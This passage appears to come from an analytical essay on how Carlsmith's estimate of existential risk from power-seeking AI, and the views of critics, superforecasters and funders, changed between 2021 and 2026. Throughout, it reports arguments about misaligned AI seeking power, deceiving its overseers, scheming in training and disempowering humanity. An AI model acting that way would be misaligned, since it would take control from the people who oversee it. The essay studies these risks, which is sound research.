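| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| *Carlsmith, April 2021* | *65%* | *5%* | *8%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
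| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Computer scientist | above 99% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Seven of the twelve estimates were below 5%, but for different reasons. Wallace's was 2% because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they were feasible, he thought them more than twice as dangerous as Carlsmith did. He put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 95% and of permanent disempowerment at 75%, against Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. He was somewhat more hopeful about alignment, at 30%, and suspected that nobody would learn to build such systems without also learning a good deal about their goals. If Wallace had come to expect APS systems by 2070 and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen to about 20%.

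Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected slower progress, but they thought that APS systems would be less dangerous too. Garfinkel gave only 15% to the premise that alignment is much harder, because he thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. He was also wary of the analogy with human evolution and of describing AI systems in terms of "objectives". He hadn't quantified his doubts in his talk and interview, but here he gave an estimate of 0.4%. Aschenbrenner thought people could probably correct a misaligned system, barring a very sudden jump in capabilities or a long, coordinated deception. He expected many competing AI systems, better cybersecurity, control over computing hardware, and help from other AI. He also gave only a 50% chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since the values of the AI systems in charge might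 be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

Thorstad's estimate is about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's because of the probabilities he gave to premises other than timelines, such as alignment (0.1%) and disempowerment (0.5%). He asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will have reason to seek power, and later did so again on his blog. In Carlsmith's version, an AI that misbehaves because of bad objectives will probably seek power too. In June 2026, Thorstad examined the leading defenses of the claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and concluded that none supports a version strong enough for the argument to work.

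The software engineer accepted more of Carlsmith's argument than the 2% suggests, giving 80% to the alignment premise and 90% to disempowerment if a trillion-dollar failure occurred. But the reviewer gave such a failure only a 10% chance, because they expected that people would learn from warning shots how to prevent it.

The pessimists doubted that people would respond so well. Kokotajlo saw many ways a useful warning might never come. Soares thought that if one did come, governments and companies would handle it badly, so people could fail at alignment even if it wasn't especially hard. Nanda thought Carlsmith had treated decisions to deploy AI too much as a rational weighing of pros and cons and had paid too little attention to bias.

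Soares (2021) gave further reasons in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He expected that a sufficiently capable AI could design nanomachines that would kill everyone at once, and that abilities like this would arrive suddenly. He argued that someone who understands 90% of how to build such a machine doesn't get one that works 90% as well. Carlsmith replied that the first planes flew only a few hundred feet and then got better. He was more persuaded by another of Soares's examples, that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't. Most of Soares's remaining hope was that there would be more time than he expected, and he said the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

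### Does multiplying six premises make the answer too low?

Several of the pessimists also objected to the method. People dislike giving extreme probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate, regardless of its content. Someone who gives 90% to each of six premises ends up at 53%, and someone who gives 80% ends up at 26%, even though both consider every step likely. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. In a world where misaligned AI has just done $1 trillion of damage, much else has probably gone wrong already, and disempowerment might be more likely than it seems now. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, which is Yudkowsky's term.

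Soares used a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith had included in an appendix, and assigned its three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, and he said even that seemed a bit too low, probably because he hadn't fully corrected for the same bias. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%.

Soares and Lifland also objected to how the argument is laid out. Carlsmith lists six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thought it made more sense to list the things that must go right for people to survive. Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which players think about reaching a position from which they can hardly lose. For AI, this would mean a world where nobody was going to deploy a system that could disempower humanity.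 He thought readers of Carlsmith's premises would tend to picture one dangerous system and forget how many companies and governments might build another. Carlsmith agreed that safety requires a world where nobody will deploy such a system, and that he could have said so more clearly. But he thought Lifland's broader suggestion, to estimate the chance of a good future, would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

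Carlsmith had foreseen the objection about multiplication. In his shorter version of the argument, he gave a 65% chance that APS systems are feasible, a 35% chance that aligning them is much harder, and a 20% chance that the misaligned ones then cause an existential catastrophe. That also comes to about 5%. He conceded that this wasn't much of a check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things must go wrong for some events to happen.

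The objection gives people who used Carlsmith's method some reason to raise their totals, but it doesn't show by how much. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) summarizes a later discussion of his model. Participants thought the model was biased toward optimism, but that reversing it, so that survival requires everything to go right, would only introduce the opposite bias.

### The revision of May 2022

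In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen since April 2021 to more than 10%. Both estimates were for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so this is one of the few cases in which someone published two estimates of the same event with the same deadline. He gave no reason in the note and left the six original probabilities as they were. Doubling the probability of either premise he had put at 40% would have raised the total above 10%, but he didn't say which premises, if any, he had revised.

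The reason Carlsmith gave for the increase, in a 2023 essay, has little to do with the reviewers' arguments. He wrote that he had realized fairly soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070. If nearly all the danger comes from worlds where they are feasible, 5% overall means about an 8% chance of catastrophe in those worlds (0.05 ÷ 0.65), and about a 92% chance that people come through safely. When he tried to imagine actually facing perhaps billions of machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be very scared, "More than 8% scared," and not 92% confident of safety.

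Carlsmith raised his estimate because he had come to trust his instincts less. For years he had accepted the argument for worrying about AI without feeling worried, and he took that as a sign that the argument might be wrong. By 2023 he thought his instincts were bad at responding to things that hadn't happened yet. He compared himself to a soldier who knows before the war that the trenches will be awful but doesn't feel it until he is in one. He thought he had arrived at 5% by looking at the danger from too far away.

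Carlsmith considered the objection that fear felt up close might be less reliable than calm reflection from a distance. For example, someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they know they'll panic on the plane. Carlsmith said it was a judgment call, but that he tended to trust his future self, who would have seen far more of what AI was like. He added that if he met advanced AI and found it less frightening than he had expected, his earlier self should defer to that too.

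Carlsmith's explanation is candid and specific, and it concerns the right part of the estimate. He changed his mind about how dangerous APS systems would be, not about when they would arrive. If he still gave them a 65% chance of arriving, an overall estimate above 10% implies a conditional one above 15%. But a skeptic couldn't easily assess his explanation as an argument. Garfinkel thought that selecting for harmless behavior might be easy, and Carlsmith's prediction of how frightened he will be gives Garfinkel no reason to think otherwise.

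Carlsmith also wondered whether he had been wrong. He noted that, by the rules of probability, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50% chance of doubling. He might have seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify the change, but if he hadn't, he thought it best to "just say oops" and try to get it right.

Carlsmith revised his estimate six months before ChatGPT came out, and before Grace's list, Thorstad's blog and Sempere's notes, so he can't have been reacting to any of them. He did say in the essay that the previous six months or so had made him more worried at a gut level, as language models improved and companies began to race, but by then his estimate had already more than doubled.

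He could have been reacting to the ten early reviews. Seven gave estimates below his, and the median of all ten was 2%, so raising his estimate moved him further from most of his reviewers. But the mean was about 16%, because Kokotajlo and Soares gave such high estimates. The reviews could therefore have been a reason to raise or lower a 5% estimate, depending on whether he used the mean or the median. Carlsmith didn't say he had used either.

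Carlsmith's example of the mistake was a person who gives a vague overall probability without first asking how worried they would be if a frighteningly capable AI existed. In a footnote, he thanked Kokotajlo, one of the pessimists, for pointing out some of these dynamics to him years earlier, and directed readers to Kokotajlo's review. Grace, the best-known internal skeptic of 2022, also helped Carlsmith explain why he should have been more worried. He knew her list of counterarguments well by then, and he thanked her for extensive discussion. Her contributions included the remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract because it is still 1935.

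### The superforecasters' review

Few of the twelve reviewers had a tested record as forecasters. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set out to recruit outside reviewers with such a record through Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects with superforecasters. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the project and paid for it with a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith had already raised his estimate by then.

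Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them experts on AI, read the report and answered almost the same questions as the earlier reviewers. They first answered alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and where other superforecasters added their own forecasts. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the first round and the last.

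| | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
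| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final overall answer was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate and less than a tenth of his revised one. But they gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises, including the one about alignment. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from misaligned AI by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance at 38% (40% × 95%), while the superforecasters' estimates work out to 2% (5% × 40%).

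Some of that gap may come from the wording of the last premise. In the first round, nine of the twenty-one gave at least a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and eight gave 20% or less. A split that wide suggests that some understood the question differently from others, though they may also have disagreed about whether a world run by AI could go well. Carlsmith regarded the premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record doesn't help much.

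The group's results are weak evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because multiplying medians from a group doesn't give the view of any one person in it. In May 2023 the overall answer was five times as high as the product of the six premises, which is consistent with the fallacy, but in September the product had been three times as high as the overall answer. The individual answers are better evidence. One AI expert gave an overall probability of 15%, with premises that multiply to about 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with premises that multiply to less than 0.01%. At least some careful forecasters, then, arrive at much lower numbers when they multiply than when they answer directly, though it is harder to say which of their numbers to believe.

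The superforecasters also answered a separate question about what would happen if AGI existed by 2070. Their median answer was a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential because people had lost control of AGI. That estimate covers 130 more years than the 8% that Carlsmith came to think was too low, which runs only to 2070. For 2070, their estimates of 1% overall and 80% for APS systems imply a conditional estimate of only a little over 1%. They also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that they differed enough to justify so large a gap.

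### How Carlsmith responded

The results came out in October 2023. Carlsmith said that he had updated somewhat toward the superforecasters but not heavily, and he gave three main reasons for not updating further. The arguments in their reviews hadn't moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers when he didn't find the reasoning persuasive, especially on questions about the distant future, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he had already taken some of this disagreement into account, because he knew that many thoughtful people considered the danger smaller than he did.

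He said he would have become more confident in his own view if the superforecasters' estimates had been higher than his, so consistency required him to become at least a little less confident when they were lower. The update was small because he thought he would have predicted the result. He combined their estimates with similar evidence, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts argued about such risks. Explosive growth from AI also did not seem to be priced into financial markets or expected by academic economists. Together, this evidence had made him "somewhat more skeptical" of the conclusions he had reached by his own reasoning.

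He also acknowledged that written arguments might not show what superforecasters are good at. Their skill may lie mostly in how much weight they give each consideration, which is hard to convey in a review. If so, finding their arguments unpersuasive is a weaker reason for setting aside their estimates than it first appears.

This is Carlsmith's clearest statement that skeptics had lowered his confidence, and it refers to their estimates rather than their arguments. He didn't publish a new probability, so the size of the change is unknown. He could have gone from 15% to 12%, for example, and still described his estimate as above 10%.

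### Double digits in 2025

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the AI made by the company Anthropic. In an explanation of the move published on 3 November, he wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a "significant (read: double-digit) probability of destroying the entire future of the human species". He said that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in this, and that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical person at Anthropic was.

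"Double-digit" covers anything from 10% to 99%, and the statement has no deadline. He also didn't explicitly limit it to power-seeking AI, though he discussed misalignment more than any other danger. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 12% in 2022 could have said the same thing in 2025 without having changed their mind. So the statement shows that he was still concerned after the superforecasters' review and several more years of criticism, but not that his concern had grown.

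The reasons he gave do suggest that he had become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and he said that thinking it through in detail had made him feel worse about the situation. The plan, as he described it, was either to get lucky or to get AI to solve the problem. Luck would mean that controlling systems smarter than people didn't require major scientific advances in a short time. Otherwise, researchers would have to rely on less capable AI systems to make those advances. They would have little experience with these systems, would find it harder and harder to check the systems' work, and couldn't be sure that the systems weren't working against them. They also couldn't learn from the most important failures by trial and error, and companies and governments would be pressing them to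 hurry.

He thought this plan was much more promising than some of its prominent critics did, but nowhere near good enough. These claims concern how hard alignment is and how well people will cope with it, which his third, fourth and fifth premises covered in 2021. He hasn't given new probabilities for those premises, and he seems to have published no overall estimate since November 2025.

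## What the funders said: the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

Carlsmith said his estimates were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund published its own probabilities about AI that mattered to its grantmaking, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. It said in advance how large a change it would pay for, so if a skeptic had won one of the largest prizes, that would have been clear evidence that criticism could change a major funder's views.

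### The Future Fund's prize

Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgment calls that other people hadn't examined closely enough. He thought the focus on AI might turn out to be "a misguided sideshow", but also that the fund might need to focus on AI even more, or might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Knowing which was true would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

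The estimates were Beckstead's and, according to a footnote, didn't necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's donors. He meant them as fair betting odds.

| | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
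| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

To define AGI, he pictured a world where, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI would count as AGI if it transformed the world about as much as that would. An AI that wiped out humanity or drastically limited its future would count automatically, so by this definition AI that falls short of AGI can't cause an existential catastrophe.

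Beckstead didn't give an unconditional estimate, but his other figures imply one. If his probability of AGI rises at an even pace from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100, it reaches 39% in 2070. He said he gave years near the start of the forecast about twice as much weight as years near the end of the century, which makes it about 41%. Taking 40% as a round figure,

0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06,

or about 6%. The 2070 deadline applies to AGI and not to the catastrophe, so his estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 would have been a little lower if he thought that some of the danger would come later.

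This is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but Beckstead put the chance of AGI by 2070 well below Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems, and he thought AGI would be nearly twice as dangerous. He found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low in total, and said he would probably change his mind if someone showed him that the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises should be much higher or lower.

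The thresholds were easier for skeptics to reach than for pessimists. To lower his estimate from 15% to 7%, Beckstead needed evidence about 2.3 times as likely if AGI would be safe as if it would be catastrophic. To raise it to 35%, he needed evidence about three times as likely if AGI would be catastrophic as if it would be safe. For the $1.5 million prizes, the factors were about 6 for skeptics and 17 for pessimists.

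The fund also offered prizes for work that didn't reach a threshold. It offered $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions, and another $200,000 for the standard critique of its position. The three most informative analyses would receive $50,000 each, and the next few $15,000 each. Beckstead named three older works that might have won the prize for a critique, including a 2021 work by Garfinkel. So he already saw some value in skeptical writing, and his estimate was still 15%. He said that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but wouldn't have won large prizes, which suggests that none of them had moved his estimate as far as a threshold.

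Entrants had reason to distrust the judges, who worked for a fund that had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. Beckstead responded by arranging for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, to independently review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000 to one such entrant per question. He called the panel a lay jury and acknowledged that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-range questions.

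This might have helped pessimists more than skeptics. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report that same month gave a median of 0.3% for catastrophe by 2070. If the jurors had started with similar estimates, a skeptical essay could hardly have lowered them much further, and the jurors would have had to imagine how the essay should affect someone whose estimate was 15%.

Forum members found other problems with the rules. The large prizes paid nothing for partial progress, so someone who moved Beckstead from 15% to 10% might receive only one of the smaller awards. A writer with good evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out the evidence for one side. The three-month deadline favored people who already had their arguments ready. An essay arguing that the danger was real but that grants couldn't reduce it appeared to be ineligible, although it would have mattered just as much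 to the fund's spending.

Another commenter thought that outside experts would want to know why earlier criticism had changed so little before working for weeks on more. Beckstead had drawn on several Open Philanthropy reports about AI timelines and economic growth, and the commenter quoted academic reviewers who had sharply criticized some of them, including an economist who put the chance of explosive growth at about zero. Others replied that the quotations made the reviews seem more negative than they were, and that some reviewers objected to the reports' precision without saying that the probabilities were too high. Beckstead had explained at some length why he expected AGI when he did, but he said much less about why he put the danger at 15%, which made that number harder to criticize.

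FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about seven weeks after the prize was announced, and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether the prize could work. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would be paid. The fund had given clear estimates before the prize, but there are no later ones to compare them with.

### Open Philanthropy's position in 2016

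Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015 but never set out its assumptions as the Future Fund had. Its main early statement was *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization and led it for many years. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than AGI, because an AI that was good only at certain kinds of science might qualify.

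Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three researchers he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He called them close friends and warned that they weren't a representative sample. Sempere's later complaint about selection applies here, because researchers who thought the subject was silly were unlikely to be in those discussions.

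Karnofsky was vaguer about the danger. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he expected the effects of AI progress to be mostly good, but he worried about misuse and about accidents in which a powerful system pursues a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", partly because he expected people to take precautions. He had heard very different opinions and could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year or so.

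Open Philanthropy nevertheless made AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky reasoned that the stakes were enormous, few others were funding the work, and some of it could usefully start right away. He would have kept AI as a focus area, though with lower priority, even if he had seen almost no chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A skeptic who thought catastrophe unlikely could have agreed with much of this, so persuading Open Philanthropy that the probability was low would not necessarily have changed its grants.

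The 2016 posts came two years before Garfinkel's London talk, so they describe one leader's view before the main critiques. They give a number only for when AI would arrive. Their description of the risk of catastrophe, "not a high overall likelihood," could mean 1% or 10%, so readers can't calculate how much a later estimate differs from it.

### The 2023 contest

After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version of the Future Fund's prize. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the earlier competition and hoped that people who had started entries for that competition would finish them. The contest accepted work dating from 23 September 2022, when the Future Fund announced its prize, to the end of May 2023. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 were out, and Grace, Thorstad and Sempere had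 published their criticisms.

Open Philanthropy asked contestants for essays on one of two questions. The first was the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was the probability that, if someone builds AGI by 2070, humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because people lose control of an AGI system. These are nearly the same as two of the Future Fund's questions, although Open Philanthropy described AGI by the tasks it could perform and the Future Fund described it by the size of the change it would cause.

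This time the estimates came from a group of judges. Open Philanthropy (2023) said they came from both its longtermist staff and its global health and wellbeing staff, but didn't name them, so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. Before the contest, the judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged between about 10% and 45%, and their conditional estimates of catastrophe between about 5% and 50%. Beckstead's 20% and 15% fall inside these ranges.

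The judges' estimates differed by at least as much as the Future Fund had wanted a winner to change its own. The fund's $500,000 thresholds for AGI by 2043 were 10% and 45%, matching the judges' range. Its thresholds for catastrophe were 7% and 35%, a narrower range than the judges'. Someone could have persuaded the most worried judge to go from 50% to 25% without changing the published range much, as long as another judge was still near 50%. An average would have been more useful, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish one.

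Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for six essays: two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the timing or danger of AGI, and one third on whether it clarified the ideas involved. An essay also counted as informative if it changed the shape of a judge's uncertainty without changing the central estimate. For example, a judge might come to think that AI will be either quite safe or very dangerous, depending on some unknown fact, and still put the overall risk at 20%.

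In comments on the contest announcement, Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He thought a panel made up only of Open Philanthropy employees would tend to confirm what they already believed, since like-minded groups are prone to groupthink. He said other foundations would put one or two of their own staff on such a panel and fill the rest with recognized experts. He also said they would allow at least six months for original research and wouldn't discourage entries over 5,000 words.

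Jason Schukraft, one of the organizers, replied that he worried about groupthink too. He admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they weren't used to that person's way of writing. The organizers had considered outside judges, but they wanted essays that would change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to tell whether an essay had. Thorstad's panel sounds better for discovering whether AI is dangerous, but the employees were the right people to ask whether critics could change minds inside effective altruism, provided that they then reported what happened to their estimates.

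### Six winners, most of them on the danger

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the six winners at the end of September. All six winners gave reasons to worry less about AI, or to expect it later, than Open Philanthropy's staff generally did.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an essay about interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them soon have even less, so either belief should push up long-term interest rates. Rates were low, so investors didn't seem to expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on how far they trust investors not to have overlooked AI. One forum member, who had already published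 a rebuttal, was puzzled that the judges rated the essay so highly.

The other five winners were mainly about how dangerous AGI would be. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for a reply to the "sharp left turn", a prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to new areas while its good behavior does not. People who make this prediction often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope answered that human abilities grew quickly because people began passing on what they had learned through culture, which earlier animals could barely do. AI developers already train systems on accumulated human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect the same jump.

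David Wheaton argued that scheming is less than 1% likely by default. To scheme, a model must have long-term goals of its own and understand that it is in training. Wheaton expected training to teach a model what its trainers wanted, and make that its goal, before the model met both conditions. Zach Freitas-Groff, who also won a second prize, began with past events that resemble an AI takeover or catastrophe, rather than with how AI works, and used their frequency as a starting probability.

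The third prizes went to Michael Cohen and Alex Bates. Cohen argued that an AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, because it should do only what a person might plausibly do. Bates replaced the single probability for each step toward catastrophe with a range. When he combined the ranges, most possible worlds had a low risk, and a few very dangerous ones raised the average.

The judges didn't simply reward the lowest number. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* includes an entry posted by Ted Sanders, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", which didn't win. Accepting it would have required the judges to lower even their lowest estimate by a factor of ten.

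Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

### What happened to the judges' estimates

Readers on the forum immediately asked how the judges' estimates had changed. Open Philanthropy seems never to have published those estimates. The closest answer is a short reply by Schukraft in the discussion of its announcement. He said the organization didn't have a single view, and that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. The contest had asked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's position, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical than its staff.

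Several readers were unhappy. One was "really quite upset" because it looked as if Open Philanthropy was deciding that AI was less urgent just when the problem had become most urgent. Others thought this was probably just an unfortunate impression, but still wanted the judges to say which arguments had affected them and by how much.

The readers who saw a retreat had a reasonable case. Two thirds of the score was for changing a judge's beliefs, and the six highest-scoring entries out of 135 all pointed toward less concern or later AGI. If the judges followed their own rules, at least some of them should have moved in that direction. Entrants could also argue that the danger was greater than Open Philanthropy thought, but none who did won.

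But Open Philanthropy's contest was always going to have six winners. Its prizes went to the best entries it received, whether they changed a judge's estimate by fifteen percentage points or by one, whereas the Future Fund's largest prizes would have gone only to essays that caused a large change. An essay could also score well for clarity. Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that they often found one part of an essay much more convincing than the rest. Many of the judges had presumably already heard the main arguments for alarm from colleagues who had been making them for years, so a good skeptical essay was more likely to tell them something new.

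Schukraft is probably right about the size of the change, since he helped run the contest and had no obvious reason to hide a large one. But "not a ton" could still mean a small change. If a judge went from 20% to 17%, for instance, the essays wouldn't have moved that judge much, but skeptics would still have lowered the estimate. Schukraft was also describing the judges collectively, so one of them may have changed their mind considerably.

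One of Carlsmith's reasons for becoming somewhat more skeptical in October 2023 was that financial markets did not seem to be reacting to AI, an argument also made in a winning essay. He may have learned of it from that essay or from somewhere else, but it suggests that arguments of this kind had a modest effect on at least one person at Open Philanthropy.

The measurement would now be difficult to repeat. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that its published work on AI, including material by Karnofsky, Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, broadly represented the judges' views. Karnofsky left in 2024 and the other three in 2025. If a new panel gave different estimates, much of the difference could come from who was on it. In October 2024, in an introduction to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy again said that it had no institutional view and that its staff often disagreed.

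### Spending from 2022 to 2026

Without new probabilities, the funders' grants might indicate whether the critics persuaded them. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding commitments in November 2022, shortly after the first wave of criticism and in the month FTX collapsed, but the reasons it gave had nothing to do with how dangerous AI was. It explained in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that it would have to set a higher standard for future grants, because it had more projects to choose from and because shares in Meta had fallen. Much of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

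Spending on catastrophic risks soon became a higher priority again. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024), then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders and now its chief executive, reported that the organization had nearly doubled its annual giving over two years, to more than $750 million. He also said it had revised its priorities and would expand its work on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. He wrote this six months after the contest winners were announced. The planned expansion suggests that the contest had not persuaded the leadership that AI was much less dangerous.

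The following year he said that the expansion had been too slow. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and was trying to catch up. He blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior people and on disappointment with the results of earlier technical research grants. He thought the organization had been too slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more productive. He didn't mention lower estimates of the danger, so his account doesn't suggest that skeptical critiques had slowed the grants.

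Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its spending on AI then grew very quickly, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | not given |
| AI safety research, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
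| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because creating new organizations takes so much staff time.

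Coefficient Giving's spending on AI risk rose about sixfold in the two years after 2024, when most of the critiques in this account were already public. The skeptics therefore very probably did not convince it that the danger was negligible. The increase is much weaker evidence about whether its leaders now think AI is more or less dangerous than they did in 2023.

A funder's estimate of the overall danger can rise even when the funder accepts a large part of the skeptics' argument. Suppose a funder starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years and a 20% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, for an overall danger of 4%. Critics persuade the funder to halve the second estimate to 10%, but rapid progress raises the first to 80%. The overall danger is now 8%, which gives the funder a good reason to spend more. Even if the danger had stayed at 4%, the funder might spend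 more because safety research had become more productive.

A funder may also give more to AI safety because it has more money for almost everything, even if its opinion of AI stays the same. Berger's 2026 letter says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was eager to give faster and that the AI boom would probably bring in new donors. Biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold over the same two years. Some of that growth may reflect fear that AI will help people design pathogens, but Coefficient Giving was also planning large increases for global health and farm animal welfare, where AI catastrophe is not the main concern.

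A probability also has to change quite a lot before it affects a budget. Beckstead thought a drop from 15% to 7% would significantly alter the Future Fund's thinking. Coefficient Giving has never announced such a threshold, and Karnofsky made AI a top priority in 2016 although he thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely.

### The reasons the funders gave

Coefficient Giving's leaders have been more open about their reasons than about their numbers. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, wrote that Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had felt very bold at the time. But they said some of the organization's early views about AI progress now seemed accurate or even too conservative. By then, the median forecast for AGI among users of the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033.

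In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had spent most of his career at the organization on global health and wellbeing, and was at first skeptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it hadn't. He wrote that people who predicted AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had, and that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. He now saw continued fast progress as the default. Berger attributed his reduced skepticism to this progress in AI capabilities, but gave no probability of catastrophe before or after the change.

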